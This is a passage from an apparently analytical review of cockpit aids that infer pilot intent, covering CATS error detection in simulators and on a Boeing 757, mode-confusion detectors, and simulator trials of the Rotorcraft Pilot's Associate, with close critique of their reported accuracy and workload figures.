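Of the 13 per cent of actions that GT-CATS failed to explain, the largest group, about 36 per cent, were turns of the heading dial while the autopilot was following the programmed route. The dial has no effect on the aircraft then, but pilots used it to line up the heading marker on the map with the route, which made it easier to check that the aircraft was on course. The designers hadn't thought of this, so the model had no entry for it. Altitude settings like the one in the example made up another 15 per cent. Other failures occurred when a pilot acted slightly before the program moved on to the next subphase. If a pilot began setting up the autopilot below 1,000 feet, for instance, the relevant entries weren't yet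 available.

Callantine and colleagues hadn't tested these repairs, though all are sensible and most look easy. They found the gaps by studying the 2,089 actions and then estimated how many of the same actions the repairs would cover. Other pilots would no doubt have habits that the model lacked, so the estimate can only be checked on new flights. A repair can also make the program miss errors. If the model allows a pilot to turn the heading dial while following the route, the program can treat that action as normal even when the pilot mistakenly believes the dial is steering the aircraft.

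Counting the 2 per cent as successes is more defensible, because these actions were genuine errors and failing to explain them was the correct result for GT-CATS. But they still do not belong in a figure for actions explained. Without them, the projected figure is 92 per cent and the measured figure remains 79 per cent. Many of the errors came just after take-off, when the pilot engaged the autopilot and pressed the vertical navigation switch as the next step in the procedure, without noticing that the autopilot had already begun to level off at the cleared altitude. None of the errors threatened the safety of the flight.

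### Predictions that pilots did not fulfil

These percentages leave out 317 actions, about six per flight, that GT-CATS predicted but the pilots never performed. The pilots performed the other 1,107 actions it predicted, so the 317 made up about 22 per cent of its predictions.

Callantine and colleagues give two reasons why pilots didn't take the predicted actions. Sometimes the situation changed before the pilot acted, for example because a new clearance replaced the old one. At other times the pilot chose a different mode from the one predicted, which counted as both an unfulfilled prediction and an unexpected action. The 982 unexpected actions far outnumber the 317 unfulfilled predictions, mostly because pilots took extra actions when they changed modes or adjusted settings that didn't need adjusting.

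The researchers recorded only one error of omission in the whole study, when a pilot forgot to engage a heading mode before take-off. An assistant that reminded the pilot about each of the 317 unfulfilled predictions would have given more than 300 unnecessary reminders and one useful one. GT-CATS cancels a warning when it can explain what the pilot did instead, but Callantine and colleagues do not report how many of the 317 led to a warning.

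### Who decided what was correct

One experimenter played the air traffic controller, monitored GT-CATS, and recorded whether its explanations were correct. Callantine and colleagues do not mention a second scorer. The experimenter could issue extra clearances when a pilot strayed from the scenario, and these made up 18 per cent of all clearances in the study.

For most switches this leaves little room for bias, since anyone can check which mode engaged. Dials leave more room, because a pilot can adjust the speed both while the autopilot is levelling off and once it is holding the altitude. If the adjustment comes near the change from one mode to the other, the panel doesn't show which mode the pilot made it for. Callantine and colleagues report that the program's revisions went wrong in this case. Someone who has just read the program's answer may be more inclined to agree with it when the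 panel is ambiguous.

The researchers also needed judgement to sort the failures. They reran GT-CATS on the recorded data and went through the outcomes one at a time, separating pilot errors from gaps in the model. They counted an action as an error if the pilot did it out of order, tried to engage a mode that wasn't available, or did something that an automatic change of mode had made unnecessary. They did not count browsing, even when it began with an unsuitable choice. A stricter definition would have reclassified some of the program's failures as pilot errors.

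## Detecting crew errors by inferring intent, from 1999 on

GT-CATS was correct when it found no explanation for a pilot's mistake. From 1999, Callantine used the same program, under the shorter name CATS, specifically to look for mistakes.

CATS predicts what the crew should be doing. If a pilot's action doesn't support any valid way of doing that, the program reports a possible error of commission. If the crew doesn't take a predicted action, it reports a possible error of omission. Callantine (2003), in *Detecting and Simulating Pilot Errors for Safety Enhancement*, also describes a category for the right action with the wrong value, such as setting the altitude dial to 15,000 feet after a clearance to 16,000.

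To detect omissions, the program starts a timer when it predicts an activity. It reports nothing if the pilot performs that activity, or an acceptable alternative, before the time runs out. Callantine notes that the time allowed should depend on the situation. CATS handles unexpected actions as GT-CATS did, by checking later flight data for their effect.

The script aid of the early 1980s compared actions with a stored order of steps, but CATS stores no order. Instead, completing one step changes the aircraft's state so that it meets the model's conditions for the next. Two procedures can therefore overlap without causing an alarm. The method assumes that the aircraft is working. If a mode switch had a broken contact, the mode wouldn't engage, and CATS would record the press as a pilot error.

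### From a cockpit aid to a tool for analysts

In *An intelligent aid for flight deck procedure performance*, Callantine (1999) presented the Task Caddy, a prototype that used CATS to help pilots with new procedures. New procedures suit such an aid because crews have had little practice with them. The procedures' designers have also just written down the correct way to perform them, so the model is less likely to lack a legitimate method.

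Callantine's next papers mostly used CATS to help researchers and airlines study what crews had done. In *Online Analysis of High Fidelity Simulation Data*, Callantine connected CATS to a full-motion simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center, where crews were trying out new air traffic procedures. An analyst outside the simulator could compare the activities CATS predicted with the crew's actions as they happened. If the aircraft was flying too fast, for example, the analyst could check whether the crew had failed to extend the speed brakes.

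The analyst could also measure the delay between a prediction and the predicted action. If crews are often slow to perform a particular step, the cockpit may not prompt them enough. In that case the procedure or the display is at fault, and warning the pilots would hide the problem without fixing it.

In *Analysis of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Data Using Model-Based Activity Tracking*, Callantine (2001) describes a case from the same simulator. A controller cleared the crew for an arrival route and told them to expect a particular approach after it. The crew could load both into the flight management computer, but had to leave a gap between them until the controller cleared the approach. If that clearance hadn't come by the last waypoint before the gap, they had to switch the autopilot to heading hold and wait for instructions. One crew closed the gap too early and then failed to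 engage heading hold at the waypoint, so the autopilot followed the programmed route and turned the aircraft off its assigned path.

Many airlines already search their flight data for departures from normal limits. An experienced analyst would almost certainly have noticed this turn on a plot, but would have needed much longer to find out why it happened. CATS identified both the closed gap and the missing switch press.

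The closed gap is the more useful of the two errors to catch, because the crew still had time to undo it. But it is also the more debatable error, because closing the gap early gets a job done before the approach becomes busy, and nothing would have gone wrong if the clearance had come in time.

A recent system similar to the Task Caddy is an augmented-reality assistant that includes a tool for monitoring copilots. *Design and Implementation of the Transparent, Interpretable, and Multimodal (TIM) AR Personal Assistant* (2025) defines errors as departures from the required actions in the mission computer's log. One participant flew the same task three times. On the second attempt, errors in one procedure fell from over 70 per cent to zero, but new ones appeared in another procedure around the change from preflight to flight. Someone repeating a flight would probably improve without an assistant,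 so the result is weak evidence that the guidance works, though it does show developers where pilots may need more guidance.

### A slip aboard a Boeing 757

Callantine, in *Activity Tracking for Pilot Error Detection from Flight Data*, moved from simulators to a real aircraft, NASA Langley Research Center's Boeing 757 research aircraft, which recorded data more than five times a second. An observer wrote down the controllers' clearances because the aircraft had no datalink to supply them. The recordings did not include what the pilots typed into the flight management computer, so CATS could check how they used the autopilot panel but not how they programmed the computer.

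Computing speed was no longer an obstacle. CATS processed the 757's data at 12 to 22 times real time, whereas the Pilot's Associate had needed six minutes to compute one minute of flight.

In the published example, the aircraft is level at 12,000 feet when the crew receives a clearance to climb to 16,000. The episode lasts about 42 seconds:

1. CATS compares the altitude dial with the clearance and predicts that a pilot will turn the dial to 16,000.
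2. A pilot instead presses the switch for vertical navigation. CATS hasn't predicted this, because its model requires the correct altitude to be on the dial first. It waits for more data.
3. The autopilot is still holding 12,000 feet. In the model, pressing this switch should engage vertical navigation. The mode hasn't engaged, so CATS flags the press as an error.
4. A pilot starts turning the altitude dial. The value is still wrong, but CATS doesn't flag it because the pilot hasn't finished.
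5. One pilot presses the vertical navigation switch again while the other is still turning the dial. CATS later flags this press too. When the dial reaches 16,000, it marks the altitude setting as correct.
6. A pilot presses the switch for flight level change, perhaps because vertical navigation didn't engage. CATS is now predicting vertical navigation, which the model prefers.
7. A pilot presses the flight level change switch a second time. The mode engages, and CATS accepts both presses as a valid alternative.
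8. With the aircraft climbing, the crew presses the vertical navigation switch once more. This time the mode engages, and CATS marks the press as correct.

The crew took six actions to do a job that needs two. CATS flagged two of the four extra actions, including the initial slip, and accepted the other two because the mode they called for did engage.

The two published accounts differ on one detail, the dial's initial setting, which the later account gives as 10,000 feet. If the aircraft was at 12,000 feet, the dial already differed from its altitude, and it is unclear why vertical navigation failed to engage. CATS would have flagged the press in either case.

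Callantine calls the errors insignificant, and the crew corrected them without help. But they are typical, since trying to engage vertical navigation or flight level change before setting a new altitude was also one of the more common errors in the GT-CATS evaluation.

This was the only slip CATS detected in data from several flights. The crews may have made very few mistakes, or CATS may have missed some. Finding out would require an independent review of the same flights.

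### An error, or a plan missing from the model

As with OPAL, an action that CATS can't explain may be a mistake or part of a sensible plan missing from the model. Callantine acknowledged this in the simulator work.

The GT-CATS evaluation gives some idea of how often each happens. Pilot errors were 2 per cent of all actions, and GT-CATS failed to explain 21 per cent correctly. Suppose an aid had warned the crew about every action in that 21 per cent. The action counts below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

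| | As built | If the proposed fixes worked |
|---|---|---|
| Actions without a correct explanation | 439 (21%) | 167 (8%) |
| Pilot errors among them | 42 | 42 |
| Share of warnings that would be right | 10% | 25% |
| False alarms per flight | 8 | 2.5 |

As built, the aid would have been right in about one of every ten alerts. The fixes would have raised that to one in four, which still means three false alarms for each genuine error it caught.

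The estimate is slightly too low because some of the 439 actions wouldn't have set off a warning. GT-CATS had explained these actions incorrectly rather than left them unexplained, as when it attributed altitude settings to the wrong mode. Leaving out all the altitude settings raises the estimate only to about 11 per cent.

The 2 per cent also leaves out cases where a pilot set a dial to the wrong target value. GT-CATS noted that the value was wrong, but Callantine and colleagues did not count these actions among the errors because the program had correctly explained what the pilot was doing. The pilots therefore made more mistakes than the 42 in the table. Wrong values are also easier to detect reliably, since the program only has to compare the dial with the clearance and doesn't have to decide whether an unfamiliar action makes sense.

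The remaining errors are difficult to detect because they are so rare. For half its alarms to be correct, the aid could raise no more than 42 false alarms in the whole study, so GT-CATS would have had to explain about 98 per cent of the pilots' correct actions. It explained about 81 per cent. Errors are probably rarer on real flights than in a simulator with scenarios designed to make pilots change modes. If they were ten times rarer, the model would have to explain 99.8 per cent of correct actions to meet the same standard.

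An airline could avoid part of this problem by making the model its official standard. In the 2001 paper, Callantine says that safety managers would have to specify when each activity is preferred, and then make sure that crews know how to fly that way. An unexplained action would then be a departure from the airline's policy by definition. But pilots can have good reasons to depart from policy, and this definition doesn't help a program recognise those reasons.

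False alarms also matter less on the ground, because an analyst reviewing a recorded flight can dismiss nine poor leads to find a good one. A pilot who receives nine pointless warnings will stop reading them and may miss a valid one. On these figures, CATS was much closer to being useful to analysts than to crews.

Browsing also remained a problem, as it had been with the satellite operators. Callantine wanted CATS to label browsing separately from errors, but in 2003 this was still a subject for research.

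### Errors that make sense to the pilot

*Error Generation in CATS-Based Agents* (Callantine, 2003) used the model in reverse, to produce realistic errors for safety simulations. The method starts with statements that are true of the current situation, such as "altitude on the dial within limits". It changes one or more of them, and CATS predicts what a crew would do if the altered description were true. Six relevant statements give 2⁶ − 1, or 63, altered descriptions. The method then discards predictions that match a correct action.

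When Callantine applied this to the situation in the 757, a narrow search produced three possible errors: doing nothing, pressing the flight level change switch, and pressing the lateral navigation switch. A wider search also produced the crew's actual error, pressing the vertical navigation switch.

In an error of this kind, the pilot acts sensibly on a false belief. For example, a pilot may press the switch because they believe the new altitude is already on the dial. An aid should point out the false belief, because the plan itself is sound.

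The false belief is often about the automation. An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode the automation is in, and it may not lead to surprise for some time. For example, a pilot who doesn't notice that the autopilot has switched from climbing to capturing an altitude finds out only when the aircraft levels off.

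Pilots can also know which mode is active but misjudge what it will do. In an example from the 2001 paper, a crew was descending in a vertical navigation mode that follows a programmed path. They extended the airbrakes to descend faster, but the autothrottle added power to hold the speed, and the aircraft stayed on the path. A program that checked only for departures from the path would not have detected the crew's error.

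### How often pilots misread the automation

An article from the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) cites Boeing research in which pilots missed 30 to 40 per cent of mode changes on the main flight display, although a green box briefly highlights each change. The research also found that some pilots wrongly assumed that every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitude from the programmed flight plan. An aid therefore can't assume that a pilot knows something just because the display shows it. Missing a change doesn't always lead to confusion, though, since the pilot may have expected it.

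According to the article, the accident most often cited in this connection is the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 on approach to Nagoya. The crew were trying to land while the autopilot was in the mode for abandoning a landing. As the pilot pushed the nose down, the autopilot trimmed the aircraft nose-up.

*Automation surprise*, a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots by de Boer and Hurts, found that pilots experienced an average of about three automation surprises a year. Fewer than 10 per cent of the cases it reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. If those cases are typical, an airline with 1,000 pilots would have about 3,000 surprises a year, fewer than 300 of which would put the aircraft into such a state. The survey relied on pilots' memories, so it couldn't count confusion they never noticed.

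The survey also suggests how accurate a detector would have to be. If a pilot makes 300 flights a year, a surprise occurs on about one flight in a hundred. Even a detector that caught every surprise and gave a false alarm on only one flight in 20 would give that pilot about 3 correct warnings and 15 false ones a year, so five of every six warnings would be false.

Manufacturers could instead make the automation easier to understand. A clearer display helps every pilot, and the system doesn't have to infer what a particular pilot believes. *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* (2021) says the flaws of autopilot interfaces are well known after more than three decades of research, and reports that a few new designs have removed or reduced confusion and errors.

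### Comparing the pilot's intent with the autopilot's

Designers can look for possible pilot confusion before an aircraft flies. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, proposed describing both the automation and the pilot's understanding of it as sets of states with rules for moving between them. A program called a model checker then systematically searches for a sequence of events after which the automation would behave differently from what the pilot expects.

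Suppose the pilot's mental model has one rule: the aircraft always levels off at the altitude on the dial. If the real autopilot cancels the level-off when the pilot changes the vertical speed at the wrong moment, the model checker can find that sequence. Designers can then change the autopilot or the training. But the result depends on the mental model they supply and doesn't show what a pilot believes on a given flight.

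A group at Purdue University tried to detect the mismatch during flight. *Intent Inference-Based Flight-Deck Human-Automation Mode-Confusion Detection* (Lee, Hwang and Leiden, 2015) introduced the group's approach, which infers the pilot's intent and the automation's intent and compares them. Each intent combines one of three options each for speed (speed up, slow down or hold), heading (turn left, turn right or hold) and altitude (climb, descend or stay level), which gives 27 combinations.

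A master's thesis from the group, Lyu's *Flight deck human-automation mode confusion detection using a generalized fuzzy hidden Markov model*, explains how one version infers the pilot's intent and the automation's. It infers the pilot's intent by comparing the target on the panel with the aircraft's current state. If the aircraft is at 12,000 feet and the dial shows 16,000, it infers that the pilot intends to climb. For the automation's intent, it uses a hidden Markov model, which treats the intent as a hidden state and estimates it from observations such as vertical speed. The model is "fuzzy" because a very slow climb can count partly as climbing and partly as level flight. The program learns these boundaries from flight data, so it doesn't need a detailed model of each mode. Lyu, Nandiganahalli and Hwang later published the method for inferring the automation's intent in *Automation Intent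 Inference Using the GFHMM for Flight Deck Mode Confusion Detection* (2018).

In a hypothetical example, a pilot has set a target altitude of 5,000 feet, but a badly timed adjustment cancels the level-off. Up to 5,000 feet, the pilot's inferred intent is to climb, which matches what the autopilot is doing. At 5,100 feet, the aircraft is above the set altitude, so the inferred intent becomes "descend" while the autopilot is still climbing. The detector can now report a mismatch, which is useful, but the aircraft has already passed its target altitude.

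The method would also have missed the slip in the 757. The crew wanted to climb but hadn't yet set the new altitude. If the dial still showed 12,000 feet, the detector would have inferred that they intended to stay level, which was what the autopilot was doing. CATS caught the slip because it took the goal from the clearance. A detector that infers the pilot's intent from the panel can't detect errors in setting the panel, because it assumes the settings are correct.

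The group validated the method on flight data from a simulator, with problems such as a pilot turning a knob too far, too late or in the wrong direction. This is a reasonable check of the logic, but it does not show how often the detector would interrupt a crew who knew what the autopilot was doing, for instance while they waited for it to respond to a new setting.

### Detecting surprise and unusual settings

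Other researchers look for signs that the pilot has missed something, without inferring a plan. *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting in an Aircraft Cockpit* describes a simulator experiment in which alerts changed according to an eye-tracking measure of the pilot's awareness. Pilots performed better and noticed more changes but had mixed opinions of the system, and the researchers recommended training pilots to understand how it adapts. Eye tracking helps with mode changes that pilots never look at, but less with the airbrakes case, where a pilot could read the mode correctly and still expect the wrong result.

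*Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (2025) concerns the pilot's bodily reaction. Startle is a reflex to something sudden, such as a loud bang, while surprise comes from a mismatch with what the pilot expected. The two produce overlapping signals, and earlier machine-learning methods had trouble separating them. Even a perfect classifier would detect only that something had surprised the pilot, not which belief was wrong, and it would miss a pilot who was confused but calm.

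George Mason University (2026) is offering to license a more direct aid. Its developers train a model on attributes such as airspeed and pitch from historical flight records. In flight, the model estimates the probability that a change to the automation's configuration is an error, and a single display summarises the problem for the crew. The university says the aid significantly improves crews' ability to recognise and respond to such problems, but the claim comes from a description meant to attract licensees.

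Training a program on flight records could fill some of the gaps in handwritten models. With enough flights, it would have learned, for example, that the heading-dial adjustments missing from the GT-CATS model were normal. But it could also learn that a common mistake is normal, and it would have few examples of a pilot doing something unusual for a good reason. If the program produces a probability, its designers can choose the threshold for warning the crew. A threshold high enough to avoid most false alarms will also cause the program to miss some real errors.

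## Crew intent estimation in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

While Callantine was using CATS to look for crew errors, the US Army was funding the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, which used inferred intent mainly to choose what a helicopter's two pilots saw on their screens. The five-year, 80-million-dollar programme extended the Air Force's work on the Pilot's Associate. Its designers added a display that showed the crew which tasks the computer had inferred and let them correct its inferences.

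### The task network and the context model

Miller and Hannen divide the helicopter's new electronics into two parts. The Advanced Mission Equipment Package is conventional automation, with better sensors, radios and targeting systems. The Cognitive Decision Aiding System, which is the associate, merges sensor data, assesses the battlefield and the aircraft, and runs six planners that suggest things such as routes and attack positions. Its Cockpit Information Manager module controls the displays.

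The modules share two data structures. The Context Model holds the current estimate of the state of the aircraft and its surroundings. The Task Network represents all the tasks the crew can perform in the helicopter, with alternative methods for each. It is tailored to the mission plan before take-off. Each task has start and completion conditions, which either a pilot's action or a change in the Context Model can meet. The network therefore shows at any moment which tasks are active, which should come next and which the crew has finished.

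Estimating intent requires little inference as long as the crew keeps to the plan. Events move the network from one task to the next, much as an equipment failure caused OFMspert to post a replacement task on its blackboard. Estimation becomes difficult when the crew departs from the plan and no sensor has registered the reason.

The Crew Intent Estimator compares the pilots' actions and events in the world with the plans in the Task Network to determine whether the crew is following the mission or pursuing another goal. It also uses information about the side effects of tasks. For example, a turn to avoid a threat takes the helicopter off its route, and a program without that information might infer a new destination. If the estimator finds that the crew is pursuing another goal, it revises the Task Network, and the displays change to match.

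### Inferring a threat from the crew's reaction

Miller and Hannen illustrate this with a scenario lasting about two minutes. A crew flying towards an area it has to reconnoitre meets an unexpected enemy. It must now perform "actions on contact", the Army's term for what a crew does when it meets a threat. Here the crew has to manoeuvre to be harder to detect, scan with its sensors to identify the threat, and send a short report.

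If the sensors detect the enemy, the Task Network activates this task automatically. But sensors can be wrong, and those of the time could not detect every threat. Rifle fire from a tree line might not appear in the Context Model, even though the pilots know someone is shooting at them.

When no sensor has found the enemy, the estimator must rely on the crew's behaviour alone. Suppose the pilots swerve, swing a weapon round and start talking on the radio. The estimator compares this pattern with a template, a stored description of the behaviour typical of a task, and infers that the crew is performing actions on contact. The displays can then change as they would have after a sensor detection. McCoy and Boys had proposed similar reasoning from actions back to intent for fighter aircraft.

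Miller and Hannen refer to Andes, in *Assuring Human-Centeredness in Intelligent Rotorcraft Cockpits*, for the estimator's mechanism. The main choice in designing any such program is how many signs of an activity are enough to infer it. Suppose a made-up template lists four signs of contact: a sharp turn, a descent towards cover, a weapon swung to a new bearing and a radio call. In any 15-second period, each sign has an 80 per cent chance of appearing if the crew is reacting to a threat and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't.

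| Signs required | Real contacts recognised | False triggers per flying hour |
|---|---|---|
| At least two | 97% | 12.6 |
| At least three | 82% | 0.9 |
| All four | 41% | 0.02 |

Requiring three signs looks like a good compromise, though a template that counted signs would produce more false triggers than the table suggests, because the calculation wrongly assumes that the signs occur independently. A pilot who sees a power line late may turn hard, drop and call out a warning in the same few seconds, and the template would treat this as strong evidence of an enemy.

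In the scenario, the crew then decides to fight. The estimator infers this too and activates an "attack" task, which includes choosing a firing position, selecting weapons, engaging the targets and assessing the damage. This inference is harder in one respect, because a crew that intends to slip away might also turn a weapon towards an enemy as a precaution.

### How a new task changed the cockpit

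Each time the set of active tasks changes, the Cockpit Information Manager computes a new arrangement of the cockpit. It does so roughly as follows:

1. It assigns each task to the pilot, the copilot, the automation or some combination of them, choosing among options that people have approved beforehand.
2. It looks up the information that each person needs for the task, in order of priority, and finds symbols, sounds and screen space to convey it.
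3. It estimates how much work the arrangement would give each pilot.
4. It scores the arrangement, with penalties for such things as unmet information needs and departures from what the pilots expect.
5. If time allows, it looks for an arrangement with a better score. It then sends the best one to the displays.

Most of these calculations produce no visible change, but when the crew meets an enemy, several things may change at once. Each pilot's three large screens will now generally show a sensor page, a map and a flight page. The map replaces the route and other navigation marks with symbols for the threat and the areas it can see or shoot into. It also zooms in, because the pilots need detail around the threat more than a view of the whole route. If the crew goes on to attack, a weapons page may replace the copilot's flight page.

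These changes are useful if the inference is right, but if the crew intends to fly straight on, the map no longer shows the route they are trying to follow.

The manager also positions pop-up windows. When the equipment recommends a firing position, it explains the recommendation in a large window with nine scores. The window's usual place may be on top of an enemy vehicle, so the manager looks for a spot where it hides nothing important. Funk and Miller write that the manager could accept the penalty for putting information where a pilot doesn't expect it. For example, if the penalty is three points for moving the window and ten for covering the enemy vehicle, the manager will move the window.

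The penalties would also have reduced the effect of some wrong inferences, since a minor task might not justify rearranging the screens. They would have helped less when the system wrongly inferred actions on contact, because information about a threat has such a high priority that it would usually outweigh the penalty for surprising the pilots.

Task allocation depended on the same list of active tasks. The design let the pilots mark one authorised way of dividing a task as strongly preferred. The manager would weigh that preference against benefits such as lower workload, so it could still choose another authorised option when the preferred pilot was busy.

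### Four buttons for correcting the computer

Apache crews spend much of their time coordinating with each other, nearly a third of it by one informal estimate made early in the design work. They discuss what they are doing, what they plan to do next and what they want each other to do. A computer that infers the crew's tasks without displaying its inferences is not part of this discussion, and the pilots find out what it has inferred only when a screen changes.

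The designers therefore put four small buttons with text displays at the upper right of each pilot's main instrument panel. The text showed:

- the current mission context;
- the pilot's most important task;
- the copilot's most important task;
- the associate's own most important task.

A pilot who disagreed with the inferred task could press a button to override it and enter another. Miller and Dorneich describe this as letting the pilot tell the system, more or less, that the crew didn't intend to attack and that it should stop helping them do so. This correction is more useful than closing an unwanted page, which leaves the "attack" task active and may lead the system to bring up another page a moment later.

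GT-MOCA had also shown satellite controllers the activities it inferred, but more fully than in four lines of text. The four-line display suits a helicopter better because a pilot can read it at a glance, but it gives no reasons for the inferences. If the mission button reads "actions on contact", the pilot can't tell from the button whether a sensor has found something or the computer has misinterpreted a turn.

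The buttons also made the associate partly adaptable, because the pilot could change the task the computer proposed. This took effort only when the computer was wrong. But the pilot had to look at the panel to correct it, and pilots are least likely to do that in the first seconds of a fight.

### Eight pilots in a simulator

In February and March 1998, eight pilots tested the associate in Boeing's full-mission simulator at Mesa, Arizona. They trained and flew in four fixed two-person crews. Over two weeks, the pilots averaged 13.9 hours of classroom training and 10.8 hours in the simulator.

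The crews flew half their missions with the complete associate and half with the advanced equipment alone. Each crew flew 14 short scenarios designed to exercise particular functions, then four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes. The full missions were realistic, with people playing the command post, the artillery and up to three accompanying helicopters. Orders could change in flight, and the crews chose their own tactics. The researchers balanced the missions for difficulty and varied which version crews flew first, so that practice would not favour either version.

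It was important to give both groups of missions the same equipment. If Boeing had compared the complete associate with an ordinary helicopter, part of any improvement would have come from longer-range sensors. In a separate test for the same programme, Heers and Casper (1998), in *Subjective Measurement Assessment in a Full Mission Scout-Attack Helicopter Simulation*, compared the advanced equipment with a more basic set. The pilots reported less workload and better situational awareness with the advanced set.

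The pilots answered questionnaires after their last full mission in each condition. The team had set a pass mark of 3.5 out of 5, on average, for each of four display behaviours: selecting pages, selecting symbols, placing windows, and panning and zooming the map. Three of the four passed. On average, pilots reported having to override or correct the manager's choices between "seldom" and "now and then". Symbol selection did much better, averaging halfway between "seldom" and "never".

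The pilots also rated the manager as almost always predictable, which is a little surprising for a system that rearranged screens on its own. Perhaps they had learned in training which tasks brought up which displays, and so could anticipate even the changes they did not want.

### What pilots were rating when they rated intent estimation

The main evidence that the Crew Intent Estimator worked is its average rating of 4.15, just above "frequently", for recognising actions on contact. This was the only task it covered in these trials.

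But the rating covers more than the estimator. Miller and Hannen describe it as how often the task was triggered when the crew's intent *or the mission context* made it appropriate. A sensor contact could activate the task automatically, without any interpretation of the pilots' actions. A pilot who saw the right displays appear could not easily tell whether the estimator or a sensor contact had triggered them. If sensors detected most of the threats in the simulation, the associate could have earned a high rating even with a poor estimator.

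The 2.40 for false triggers is ambiguous in the same way. The estimator may have misread a manoeuvre, or a sensor may have correctly detected an enemy that the crew had already decided to ignore, in which case the automatic rule was at fault. Better templates would help with the first error but not the second, because the rule does not use the pilots' behaviour.

Miller and Hannen planned to find better ways to inhibit the task, or to distinguish the crew's intent, during a deliberate attack. A crew making a planned attack expects to find the enemy, so it doesn't need the displays for an unexpected contact. But the sensor readings and many of the crew's actions would be much the same in both cases. The software could use the mission plan to tell them apart, if it gave the plan enough weight.

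The two averages also don't show what share of triggers were correct, because that depends on how many chances there were for correct and false triggers. For example, suppose a crew reacts to five threats and flies on past twenty others. If "frequently" means four times in five and the false-trigger rating means one time in five, the associate would start the task correctly four times and wrongly four times. Half of the resulting display changes would be mistakes, yet the pilots might honestly give the same ratings they gave in 1998.

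Pilots rated the task-awareness buttons on a scale where 4 meant "of considerable use" and 5 "extremely useful". The mission context averaged 4.4, the pilot's and copilot's tasks 4.3 each, and the associate's task 4.0. Some pilots complained of too little training with the buttons. Since the estimator was running for only one task, most of what the buttons displayed must have come from the mission plan and the automatic triggers. The ratings are therefore good evidence that pilots want to see and correct the computer's list of tasks, however that list is produced, but weaker evidence about inferring tasks from behaviour.

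### The fall in workload

The pilots also rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about the demands of a task and the effort and frustration it involves. The average workload score was 57 with the advanced equipment alone and 46 with the associate.

| Scale | Equipment alone | With the associate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 54.5 | 40.3 |
| Time pressure | 62.1 | 45.7 |
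| Effort | 62.6 | 48.5 |
| Frustration | 52.8 | 45.6 |

Mental demand fell as well. All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for frustration, which narrowly missed the usual threshold.

The overall difference was significant at the 5 per cent level, but the analysis seems to have treated the eight pilots as independent cases. The two people in a helicopter fly the same mission and face the same enemies, so a hard flight raises both their scores. With only four crews, the result is less certain than the test implies. The fall is still large and consistent enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

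Its cause is much harder to determine, because adding the associate gave the crew merged sensor data, six planners and automatic display management all at once. Miller and Hannen acknowledge that their contributions are difficult to separate. As in the Ally experiment, there was no comparison with a version without the inference. That version would have been the complete associate with the Crew Intent Estimator switched off, so that only the mission plan and the automatic triggers selected tasks. Because the estimator covered a single task, four crews might have been too few to detect the difference.

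The evidence on performance is mixed too. The pilots rated their effectiveness at four types of mission task more than half a point higher, out of five, with the associate. But their ratings of their own performance on the workload questionnaire did not differ reliably between the two conditions. Miller and Hannen suggest that pilots may have judged themselves against what they should have achieved with the cockpit they had. That would explain the questionnaire result, though it also shows that such ratings can be only loosely related to what happened on the mission.

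### Leaving the associate switched on

Pilots could turn off any of the four display behaviours before or during a full mission, but all eight left all of them on throughout. This is stronger evidence than a favourable questionnaire answer, because a pilot who found the changing displays intolerable could have turned the behaviours off at once.

However, this evidence only covers displays. The trials left out task allocation, so no pilot had to accept the associate sending a report or taking over a job based on an inferred goal. The pilots had also just spent two weeks at the manufacturer's simulator, learning to use the system to help evaluate it. Someone in that position may leave a mildly annoying function on out of politeness or curiosity, so months of ordinary flying would be a harder test.

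### The promised performance data

Miller and Hannen wrote that the team was still analysing the quantitative performance data and would report them in a later paper. The most likely place to find them is Benes and Robertson's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate Test Approach and Results for Boeing Simulation*, presented at the American Helicopter Society's 1999 forum. Miller, Hannen and their colleague Stephanie Guerlain presented a companion paper on the Cockpit Information Manager at the same meeting.

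The designers' later public accounts don't report how often the Crew Intent Estimator was right. In 2001, Funk and Miller still relied on pilots' acceptance and lower workload as evidence, and described the tracking of intent only as "less than perfect". In 2006, Miller and Dorneich wrote that associate systems had shown they could improve human performance as well as reduce workload, but gave no performance figures.

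Mission results alone wouldn't supply that number, because a crew that ignores the wrong pages can destroy every target even if the associate repeatedly infers the wrong intentions. The buttons offered a more direct measure. Every time a pilot replaced an inferred task, the software could have recorded the inference, the pilot's entry and how long the correction took. Such a log would miss errors that nobody corrected, so the researchers would also have needed to replay parts of each mission with the crew and ask when they had decided to evade, attack or fly on. Unlike a rating of "frequently", this would have shown whether the estimator recognised a change of plan soon enough to help.

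The team planned to refine the window placement, the map controls and the triggering of actions on contact before the associate flew. In 1999 it flew on a modified Apache in two months of tests at Yuma, Arizona. Lopez reported in *Flight International* that the tests took more than 91 sorties.

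## Why aircrews accepted or rejected aids that guessed their intent

The eight pilots who flew the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate in 1998 left it switched on, although it sometimes acted on intentions they didn't have. This counts against the common claim that crews rejected these aids because the computer misread their intentions. Clear cases of rejection are also hard to find. In the 1995 Wright Laboratory proceedings, Miller and Riley wrote that no associate had yet been used enough to test whether people would use one. Later evidence comes mostly from simulator trials and test flights rather than everyday squadron use.

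Pilots complained, and they resisted giving some jobs to a computer. Perfect inference would remove only one possible reason, that the computer inferred the wrong goal. Pilots may also have objected because the computer made a decision they wanted to make, gave help they didn't need, or inferred the right goal and then did something unexpected.

### Wrong guesses

Two designers, Funk and Miller, recalled that aids that guessed intent were hard to make correct enough for their users. Their recollection is the most direct support for the claim, but they gave no error rate at which pilots lost patience.

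Taylor, Shadrake and Haugh of Britain's Defence Research Agency measured how people react when an aid gives help at the wrong time. Their experiment, reported in the Wright Laboratory proceedings, tested 12 staff members, none of them aircrew. Each person did three tasks at once on a computer: keeping a target centred, correcting gauges and moving fuel between tanks. The computer could take over some or all of the work on the gauges and the fuel. In two five-minute runs, it gave more help as the work got harder. In two others, it began to help and warned that it was about to take over a task completely, but then handed the task back just after the busiest period started.

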